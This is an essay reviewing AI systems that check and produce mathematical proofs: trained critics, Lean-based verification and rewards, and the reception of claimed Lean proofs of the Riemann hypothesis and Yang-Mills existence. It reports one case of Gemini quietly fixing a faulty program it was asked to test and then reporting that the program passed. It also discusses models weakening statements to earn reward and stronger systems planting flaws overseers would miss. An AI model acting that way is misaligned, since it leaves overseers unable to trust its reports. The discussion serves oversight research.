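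In each of the four formal classes, Claude judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound. The researchers removed every proof whose first failure was in one of these classes, about a third of the incorrect proofs. But Claude also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest mathematical classes. According to the researchers, most of these steps were correct but had failed for formal reasons, and the second model had misclassified them.

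Those proofs stayed in the collection. If the same rate held for all 4,264 remaining incorrect proofs, about 1,850 of them would teach the critic to object to a sound step. The positive labels seem much more reliable. In a separate audit, Claude disputed only one of 52 proofs labeled correct. Claude can be wrong too, so these rates are only estimates.

Training on these imperfect labels still helped. The researchers trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on their Lean labels and, separately, on PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human step labels. They tested both versions on human-graded Olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy was 66.4% with the Lean labels and 57.0% with the human ones, compared with 53.8% before training. Four commercial models scored between 81% and 85% without special training.

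The human labels worked better on ProcessBench, perhaps because its annotators ignored gaps that do not affect a solution's validity, while the Lean labels count any unjustified step as wrong. The Lean-trained critic also had little practical benefit in another test. When choosing among 16 attempts at an Olympiad problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

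It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from Lean. The researchers did not train a critic on the same proofs with labels from an ordinary language model, so the gain might come partly from training on full proofs.

The trained critic is not as reliable as Lean. One proof in the test set contains an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Lean rejected the step, and all four commercial models flagged the error, but a version of the critic with extra training accepted the whole proof.

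### Repair the code or redo the mathematics?

Magenta, which answers a problem and then tries to prove the answer in Lean, uses failures in Lean to decide what to do next. Leang and colleagues give an example in which π names a function, not the number. The problem asks how many functions from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself return every element to its starting point when applied six times.

The model misread "six times" as "seven times" and answered 1. That would be right for seven applications, because only the function that leaves everything in place has this property. The formalizer combined the original problem with the proposed answer, which gave this false statement (in slightly simplified notation):

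```lean
theorem problem_1 :
    Nat.card {π : Equiv.Perm (Fin 6) | ∀ a, (π ^ 6) a = a} = 1 := by
  sorry
```

A statement judge correctly accepted the translation, since it checks only whether the Lean statement expresses the problem and the proposed answer, not whether the answer is right. The prover then wrote a proof about seven applications instead of six, which could not pass because Magenta requires the theorem to stay unchanged. An error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics. The model solved the problem again and got 396, and Lean accepted a proof of that answer.

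Magenta could not have chosen its next step from Lean's rejection alone. It would keep trying to prove false statements if it always repaired the code, and it would discard correct solutions over a technical mistake if it always redid the mathematics.

In an experiment on the AIME 2026 competition, Leang and colleagues replaced this feedback with repeated, independent proof attempts. The system then solved 29 of 30 problems instead of all 30. On the problem it missed, the initial answer was wrong, so more proof attempts could not have helped. On the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, independent attempts verified one solution, while the full system verified all six. The reasoning model had only 7 billion parameters.

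A mistake by Magenta's statement judge can lead Magenta to accept a wrong answer, whereas a mistake by its error judge only wastes effort or makes the system give up on a correct solution, because it still needs a Lean proof before it accepts anything. Without the statement judge, the system certified five wrong answers on AIME 2026. Three rested on Lean statements that were weaker than the problem or had the answer built in, one on a statement that left out an essential part, and one on a mistranslation of the geometry.

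Repeated attempts give the statement judge, like any checker, more chances to accept an unfaithful statement. One formalizer needed about 120 attempts before the system had covered every AIME problem, and the judge rejected two-thirds of the statements that compiled. If the judge accepted 1% of unfaithful statements and its errors were independent, it would have about a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 such statements.

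For the Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs, the researchers found that the written solution and the Lean proof did not always match. They added a final judge that compares the two and rejects a solution if the Lean proof leaves out a substantial part of the written argument. This guards against accepting a faulty written solution because its Lean proof is valid, but it again depends on a model's judgment.

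### Voting first, then proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to decide which answers to reward when training a model on problems without an answer key. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A separate pipeline translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If it finds one, every solution with that answer earns a reward.

Checking only the most common answer saves computation, but the system still needs a rule for when no proof turns up. Suppose five solutions give the answer 12, two give 10 and one gives 15. If Lean confirms 12, those five solutions receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. Otherwise the rewards are approximately:

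| Answer | Solutions | Reward for each without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | −0.002 |
| 10 | 2 | +0.108 |
| 15 | 1 | −0.204 |

The rule slightly penalizes the most common answer and favors the more common of the other answers. The rewards add up to zero. They are small, but the training algorithm rescales them within each group of solutions, so they can still have a large effect.

In this example, the model learns to prefer 10 although nobody has checked it. If 12 was right and the pipeline failed to prove it, the training pushes the model toward a wrong answer. Lean therefore determines the reward for the most common answer, while a vote among the remaining answers, without any proof, determines the other rewards.

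The fallback nevertheless worked better than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues trained three small models and averaged their scores over nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability. The mean across the three models was:

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Known correct answers | 37.0% |
| Vote and Lean, with the fallback above | 37.1% |
| Vote and Lean, with no reward if the proof fails | 35.8% |
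| Language-model judge | 35.5% |
| Vote and Lean, rewarding the vote if the proof fails | 31.0% |

Rewarding the most common answer after a failed proof did worst because it reinforced common mistakes. Two of the three models trained this way scored zero on both AIME tests.

Even a reward based on a Lean proof was sometimes wrong. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the Lean pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. The other 15.5% were wrong, although each had a valid proof of some Lean statement. The researchers attribute the pipeline's mistakes to the steps before the proof, such as translation into Lean. The pipeline accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%.

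### What does "accepted" mean?

| System | Where unproved judgment enters | What acceptance establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Formalization | Rewriting the proof, checking the modules and weighing objections | The models found no error they considered serious |
| Theoria | Rewriting the solution and judging every step | The models considered every recorded change justified |
| LeanPRM | Sorting Lean's failures during training, and every later verdict | The trained critic found no error |
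| Magenta | Comparing the Lean statement with the problem | The Lean statement is true, and a model considered it faithful |
| JURY-RL | Translating answers during training, and the vote when no proof turns up | The answer earns a reward during training |

Magenta gives the strongest assurance about an individual answer, because anyone can recheck the Lean proof and then only has to compare one Lean statement with the problem. LeanPRM and JURY-RL use Lean only during training. This can make a model more accurate on average, but the model's later verdicts and answers come without a Lean proof.

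The systems also differ in what they leave for a person to inspect. Theoria's list of changes shows which assumption or citation a judge approved, so a mathematician can challenge that step without rereading the whole solution. This is particularly useful in fields where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions and Magenta would have trouble stating the problem. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest attaching a formal prover to the steps it can handle, which would leave fewer steps to a model's judgment.

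## How did each method fare on the Riemann hypothesis?

On November 20, 2026, two arguments for the Riemann hypothesis appeared within hours of each other. One was public only as Lean code and the other only in prose, so mathematicians checked the first with proof-checking kernels and the second by reading it.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For some complex numbers s, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have extended it to all other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are its trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If true, the conjecture would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about related functions, including Dirichlet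 L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

### A proof without a paper

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, produced the Lean proof with Claude and released it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 files. The archive has about 17 million lines of code and 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments.

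In the note, Alpöge wrote that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and many news reports repeated the figure. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the written version is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge has not published that version.

The note only sketches the mathematics. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials with repeated zeros at the points of the curve. A polynomial can have only so many zeros, counting repetitions, so the repeated zeros limit the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating one through a long chain of theta lifts, which are transformations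 that carry functions on one group of symmetries to functions on another. The chain helps to estimate a sum over primes, and its length grows like the square root of the sum's length.

Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which made some people suspicious. But anyone with a large enough computer could check the code without relying on Alpöge's understanding or the company's word.

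### Twenty-one hours of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted results as they came in. The times below are from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Check | Result | Finished on November 20 (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all the files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all | About 18:17 |
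| nanoda, whole exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads | 19:05 |
| con-leche, whole exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| con-leche, comparison of the statements | All five theorems matched | 21:19 |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted all | About 21:55 |
| Official kernel, whole exported proof | No verdict yet | Still running at 22:05 |
| comparator, full run | Statements matched, kernels not finished | Still running at 22:05 |

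Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the archive's copy of Mathlib is byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The proof uses Lean 4.33.1, which is newer than the version that fixed the summer's kernel bugs.

Some of the programs initially neither accepted nor rejected the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 declined it because they did not support one of its inductive types, and Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche. Lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them when he raised the limit. These results were not evidence against the proof, but an automatic system that treated them as rejections would have rejected it.

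Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude had helped write the proof, run the first checks and write one of the checkers, con-leche, which Breitner had only just finished. Another checker, Nanoda, is older and has a human author. Other people soon repeated the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code after Sutherland. Another group built the code in a sandbox and obtained an identical exported proof.

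The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof at 13:55 UTC on November 21, about 21 hours after Sutherland's build finished. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions and expresses "full confidence" in the result.

The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But according to Maier, the official kernel's run over the whole export had not produced a result by the morning of November 22, and neither had the kernel stages of the main comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for. The communities may have meant the file-by-file check, or someone else's run may have finished earlier. Either way, the official kernel had accepted every file, and nanoda and con-leche had each accepted the complete proof.

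### Which hypothesis did they certify?

The joint statement certifies the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, not the generalized one. The certified theorem is the one that Mathlib already defined under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. Written as a theorem still to be proved, it amounts to this:

```lean
theorem rh (z : ℂ) (zero : riemannZeta z = 0)
    (nontrivial : ∀ n : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (n + 1))
    (not_one : z ≠ 1) :
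    z.re = 1 / 2 := by
  sorry
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at z, and z is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of z is 1/2. The definition avoids two common pitfalls in Lean by using n + 1, so that the trivial zeros begin at −2 rather than 0, and by excluding the point 1, where Lean gives the zeta function an arbitrary value.

Alpöge's archive also proves four other theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's checks covered all five theorems, so the kernels accepted the generalized result too. But "generalized Riemann hypothesis" often refers to a wider family of functions, and the archive does not cover the rest of them.

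The ordinary statement was unusually easy to trust because it is short and uses only Mathlib definitions, which experts in Lean and number theory had already examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the work behind the statement, was published 16 months before the proof appeared. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the definition to make the theorem easier. Someone checking the proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture would have to read thousands of lines of new definitions.

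There was also a mathematical test of the statement. Robin's inequality says that for every whole number n above 5040,

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n,

where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and γ is a constant of about 0.577. Mathematicians have long known that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. An existing Lean formalization connects the two, and when volunteers combined it with Alpöge's proof, they obtained the inequality and put the combined result through a full comparator run. If Mathlib's definition had accidentally been much weaker than the real hypothesis, it would probably not have been enough to derive Robin's inequality.

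Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post, mentions complaints that some intermediate definitions in the code are vacuous. Other critics doubted the estimates for certain sums over primes, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. A vacuous definition in the archive could mislead someone learning from the code, but it cannot change the meaning of a theorem stated entirely in Mathlib's terms. The kernels would have rejected the proof if it had used an estimate without proving it.

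### What readers found in 940 pages

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it over 12 years without AI, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it for months. Masullo had hoped to spend another year on corrections before publishing, according to *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report from 大皖新闻. His version of the generalized hypothesis covers more functions than Alpöge's.

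About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models". Vakil did not vouch for the strategy and wrote that Masullo would have to resolve all the problems before mathematicians could accept the proof, according to 凤凰网科技's *Claude宣称攻克黎曼猜想数小时后，斯坦福数学家公布纯人类证明* (2026).

The strategy starts from a formula by André Weil that relates the primes to the zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes turned it into a trace formula, but only for finitely many primes at a time. A trace formula is an infinite-dimensional analogue of the rule that a matrix's trace is the sum of its eigenvalues. Masullo wants to extend Connes's formula to all primes. He then measures functions so coarsely that only zeros in a narrow strip can contribute to the formula, and shrinks the strip until just the line with real part 1/2 is left.

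The draft does not yet carry this out. APPSO describes these gaps:

- Section 12.3, which should assemble the contributions of the individual primes, contains only a footnote that reads "Include section."
- Chapter 13, which should derive the generalized hypothesis from the trace formula, is two pages long. The text of one theorem is just "Let F be a number field", with a footnote calling for the correct statement.
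- Chapter 14 relies on a bound from a theorem that the draft never states.
- Seventeen cross-references appear as "??".

More subtly, a theorem that the remaining primes contribute nothing uses a variable v without specifying which values it may take. A reader on the forum LessWrong who went through the manuscript with AI tools concluded that it lacks the step from finitely many primes to all of them. That step is almost equivalent to the generalized hypothesis itself by Weil's formula, so the draft may lack the hardest part of the proof. The same reader found the first six chapters largely complete and thought the trace formula for individual primes could be a real contribution.

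The AI critics' advantage was speed, since readers who had never seen the manuscript could locate serious problems in its 940 pages on the day it appeared. This does not show that the critics found in eight hours what an expert had missed in months, because Masullo and Conrad already knew about scattered gaps, and it is unclear which of the reported problems were new to them. A reader could also notice without a language model that one section had been replaced by a footnote.

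The reports also don't show that the strategy is wrong, because a missing step might still be provable. The latest news is from November 23, when Number 10 relayed Conrad's comment to Scientific American that the draft was "undergoing major revision". Experts can't judge whether the method works until they see the revised version.

### Tao's ordering

Alpöge and his collaborators announced two other results on November 20, both about fluids on which no outside force acts. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the three in order of how "digested" they are, starting with the one people can follow best:

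1. Solutions of the Euler equations can break down in finite time. This result has a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version.
2. Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can do the same. People can read the paper, and its plan is broadly clear: compute an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. But it still needs a proper write-up.
3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis has only a Lean proof. A very early look suggested that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of deep links between number theory and symmetry.

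All three proofs came with Lean code, so they are ordered by how well people understand them, not by how certain the theorems are. Tao expects the third to take some time to understand, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author for help. Maier says nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who plans a proper write-up.

Masullo's draft is not on Tao's list. Specialists can follow its general plan, but they don't know whether the plan succeeds.

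### Why Lean could not settle the draft in a day

The Lean proof passed its main checks within a day because the slow work, finding the argument and writing it in a form that a kernel can check, was already done. Alpöge's note dates that work from October 6 to November 16, almost six weeks.

Masullo's draft had not been through any such process. To formalize it, someone would first have to state each theorem in Lean, but the draft leaves some of the central ones unstated. A translator could put `sorry` in place of a missing proof, but to fill in a missing claim they would have to decide what Masullo meant. The result would at best confirm that the draft is incomplete, which readers could already see.

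Formalizing even a finished manuscript of this length would have taken longer than a day. AI agents formalized a combinatorics textbook in March, and at the same speed and cost per page, 940 pages would take about two weeks and $188,000. Unlike the draft, that textbook had complete proofs.

A critic would face the opposite difficulty with Alpöge's proof. The written version is 60,000 pages long, so even one that wrongly objected to just one page in a thousand would raise 60 false alarms, which someone would have to review.

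So the two events are not a fair comparison of the methods, because one argument was complete and already written in Lean, while the other was an unfinished draft that its author had not planned to publish for another year.

Alpöge's theorem also makes it harder to check Masullo's draft with Lean. An AI system formalizing the draft could fill the gap by citing the theorem, at least for the functions the theorem covers. Lean would accept the resulting proof, even though Masullo's own argument would still be missing its hardest step.

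## Is critique in words still needed when proofs can be formalized?

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis within about a day because several kernels had verified the Lean code, although nobody could yet explain the whole argument. If Lean can settle such a question, critics that read proofs in words may look like a stopgap. Brando Miranda of Stanford University thinks we will soon stop needing the skill of judging written proofs, and Buzzard has declined to read AI-written mathematics that came without Lean code.

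### Does only the statement need a judge?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, praises the work on benchmarks such as *QEDBENCH*, which test how well models grade written proofs, but rejects its premise. Miranda argues that people turn to AI judges because nobody can audit a long argument line by line. Once the argument is in Lean, the kernel checks it, and model training can't change the kernel's verdict, whereas a panel of AI judges can all be confidently wrong together. A judge then only has to decide whether the Lean theorem is the one its author meant. Miranda would rather measure whether AI agents can write formal theorems that cover everything they are supposed to cover. June 2026 results from VeriBench, a benchmark that tests this, suggested that they mostly couldn't.

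Miranda's earlier essay, *Asking the Right Question* (2026), presents this division of labor as a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too extensive or too hard for people to check themselves. Colleagues in Miranda's lab had worried that models write faster than anyone can read, and that students were sure of results they could not explain. Miranda replies that a person needs to follow only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, not every line of a generated proof.

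The argument applies only to proofs that someone can formalize, as Miranda says, but that limit matters less as formalization gets cheaper.

A more lasting problem is that the Lean proof can differ from the written one, as Bastounis and colleagues found with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. A referee or student still needs to know whether the written proof is correct.

Judging the statement can also be hard, and reading a model's reasoning in words can help. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2026) warns that models sometimes replace a question with an easier one. Jones prefers models that show their reasoning because it reveals how they interpreted the question and which simplifications they made.

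### Five minutes on a laptop

In July 2026 a correspondent told Buzzard that OpenAI's model Sol had answered a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck, and sent him a 12-page PDF (Buzzard, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, 2026). Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later the correspondent had a Lean version written by Anthropic's model Fable.

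The question concerned group schemes, which are geometric counterparts of groups. In an ordinary group with four members, combining four copies of any member gives the identity. Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 that breaks this rule. Buzzard scanned the 1,076 lines of Lean for code that might damage his computer, then compiled them. He needed less than five minutes to confirm that the proof compiled and that its statement, which used only concepts from Mathlib, was that such a counterexample exists.

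Buzzard had recently asked two models to write an exposition of a related theory, and he read it through without noticing that one claim was false. He then gave the document to Logos, whose AI tool was to formalize the theory, and the Logos team replied with an explicit counterexample to the claim. The attempt to formalize the text had produced an objection that Buzzard could check for himself, as a good critic would have done. He notes that such an objection is much more powerful than a complaint that an argument is hard to follow.

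The Grothendieck example was short, though, and Mathlib already had the definitions. An earlier case in Buzzard's post took longer to formalize. On May 20 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Mathematicians who had read the argument vouched for it. Six days later, the company Logical Intelligence sent Buzzard a Lean proof that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem of the 1960s, but it did not include a proof of that theorem. A complete Lean proof appeared on June 26, after Sol had generated 1.2 million lines of code.

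For those five weeks, belief in the result depended at least partly on people who had read a proof in words. The partial formalization was a sensible compromise because it covered the new argument and left out only a theorem that mathematicians had accepted for decades.

### A short statement can leave out too much

Dougherty and von Hippel (2026), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, challenge the idea that a short formal statement is easy to supervise. They mostly write about proofs that software works as intended, and they begin with definitions that accidentally make a proof trivial. A small example of this is a theorem that a sorting program always returns a sorted list:

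```lean
def mySort (_ : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem mySort_sorted (l : List ℕ) :
    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that no item in the program's output is larger than a later one. The theorem is true, but the program returns an empty list for every input. A person who checks only whether the theorem means "the output is sorted" would approve the statement, but it should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

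AI systems can also change what they are supposed to check. Dougherty and von Hippel gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to test the program. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test and reported that the program had passed.

It is also hard to decide how much of the world a formal statement should describe. A proof about a program may assume that the compiler and the chip behave as specified. RowHammer, an attack that corrupts computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring memory, violates such an assumption. Describing the chip in more detail would make the theorem more informative but also much longer, again leaving too much for a person to review. This objection is much stronger for software than for pure mathematics, since a result like Fermat's Last Theorem makes no claim about how hardware behaves.

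Dougherty and von Hippel also warn that proof assistants can fail under deliberate attack. In Agda, another proof assistant, they counted 74 closed and 9 open reports labeled as proofs of a contradiction. They wrote in January 2026, before Lean's kernel bugs that summer and the release of its verified kernels. Those kernels are an example of the "hardened proof cores" they hoped for, but verified kernels don't help when a statement leaves too much out.

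Even so, they are working on formal methods for AI security themselves and do not recommend reading proofs in words instead. They want better ways to find out what people intend and to test whether a formal statement captures it. They agree with Miranda that this is the work to be done, but think it is much harder.

### Is a proof something people have to read?

An older objection holds that a formal proof cannot give mathematicians the confidence that an ordinary proof does, even if its formal statement is perfect. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, describe a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers who believe the proof restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. This process builds confidence in the theorem. Nobody can really read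 a long formal verification, they argue, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all. They were arguing against program verification, which they predicted was "bound to fail".

One of their own examples shows what formal checking can add. An American and a Japanese group had announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third proof eventually supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. Reading the proofs had not settled the question because they consisted of complicated calculations, which a kernel is most useful for checking.

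Formal proofs can also gain trust through a social process. People recompiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, rechecked it with other kernels and built on it, so confidence in it grew gradually, which De Millo and colleagues thought could not happen with formal proofs. But nobody has restated the argument in their own terms, which De Millo and colleagues describe as part of how mathematicians absorb a proof.

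Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a more personal version of the objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes in saying that he does not know a result until he has tried to doubt it and failed. For example, someone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't happen. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but knowing that a proof passed Lean's check does not give a reader the experience of being convinced.

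By this standard, mathematicians know very few theorems, since most people who cite Fermat's Last Theorem have never worked through its proof. Lean is also an unusual authority, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat its check. Accepting a proof because a critic approved it is also an appeal to authority, and a weaker one. A critic's objections fit Friedman's ideal better, because readers can test them and the author can answer them.

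*Epistemic Value of Proof*, a work of philosophy, goes further and argues that an informal proof's value does not depend on whether it could be formalized. On this view, a formal error matters because it is a sign that the reasoning differs from successful mathematical reasoning. That may explain why mathematicians learn from written proofs, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular 200-page argument is right.

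### Five experts for a computer-checked proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Half of a Millennium Prize problem is to prove that it exists as a mathematically precise theory in four dimensions, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean proof that it does. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, took charge of the material before its release.

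The committee's members were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean code matched the informal treatment, according to a November 3 statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues. They did not spend their time rechecking Lean's inferences. Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reports that they planned to publish the Lean proof first and leave the 1,147 written pages for later. The committee announced the release of the Lean proof on November 9, with part still missing, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026).

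On November 25 the committee gave its verdict in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" because it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on.

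This supports Miranda's position fairly well. The committee writes that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the proof establishes the announced theorem. But comparing what was proved with the announced theorem took five specialists several weeks, while Buzzard checked the group scheme in minutes. The complaint about credit concerns neither the proof's validity nor its statement, so a judge who looked only at the statement would not have raised it.

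The delay also removed one of Lean's main advantages, because outsiders could not run a kernel on the proof while it was secret and had to take the word of OpenAI and the committee. The members still think a short, fixed review period is useful, but they have agreed that until physicists have discussed the policy, they will not delay further releases. They have now released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

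### What is the checking for?

Miranda and Friedman disagree largely because they want different things from a proof. Lean is the better way to find out whether a theorem is true, once people trust the statement. Individual mathematicians can now use it on their own papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model, and Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests formalizing a proof one is unsure of to see where it breaks. This works only if the AI system does not silently repair the mistake. Running a critic first takes little effort and may save the work of formalizing a broken argument.

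Lean helps much less with understanding, as Buzzard himself acknowledges. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he writes that recent AI proofs often come with "super-human confidence" in their correctness but little clue to where the ideas are. He cites Scholze's comparison of elliptic curves with record-breaking ranks, where the rank measures how many independent rational points a curve has. The curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, while the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations. Scholze said mathematicians had not really learned anything from the newer curves.

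Code that nobody can work with is also of little use for further research. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind the eight-dimensional sphere-packing project found it better to throw away the AI-generated code than to clean it up. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues still want most of mathematics in Lean, but in libraries that people can explore and reuse. A critic cannot supply understanding either, but it can point out where an explanation skips something, while Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof, whether or not anyone has explained it.

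Teaching depends even more on words. Friedman's teachers challenged his arguments even when they probably had no doubt about the result, because they wanted him to learn to defend it. A Lean proof of the same theorem would have confirmed the result, which they were not questioning. A critic that identifies the weak sentence and asks why it follows acts more like a teacher, and Lean can help by confirming that the objection is sound.

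Neither method is designed to settle who deserves credit. Lean records which lemmas a proof uses, but the code may not cite the paper an idea came from, and a library lemma does not show who first thought of it. A critic with access to the literature could look for missing citations, but the final judgment belongs to people who know the history of the problem, as it did for Yang–Mills.

In training, the choice between formal checking and critique depends on what the model should learn. Lean's pass-or-fail result is a good reward for finding proofs of statements that people have fixed in advance, because the kernel applies the same rules as the model improves. If the model also writes the statement, it can earn the reward by making the statement easier. A model that should learn to write clear proofs for people still needs a critic.

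As a way to oversee systems stronger than their users, Miranda's proposal works best when a question can be stated briefly in trusted vocabulary. Miranda is more ambitious and thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be described formally. But someone would then have to check that a formal definition of love matches what people mean by it, and comparing a statement with its intended meaning is hardest in cases like this. Where no adequate formal statement exists, people have to rely on arguments in words, and a critic's objections are then worth more than its approval.

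Even when a claim can be stated formally, it matters who writes the statement. One reader of Dougherty and von Hippel's post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI assistance as possible, so that any mistakes will hopefully be random rather than manipulation by the AI. An overseer can do the same before the system starts work. If the system writes the statement, the overseer has to look for flaws that a stronger system may have chosen because people would miss them.
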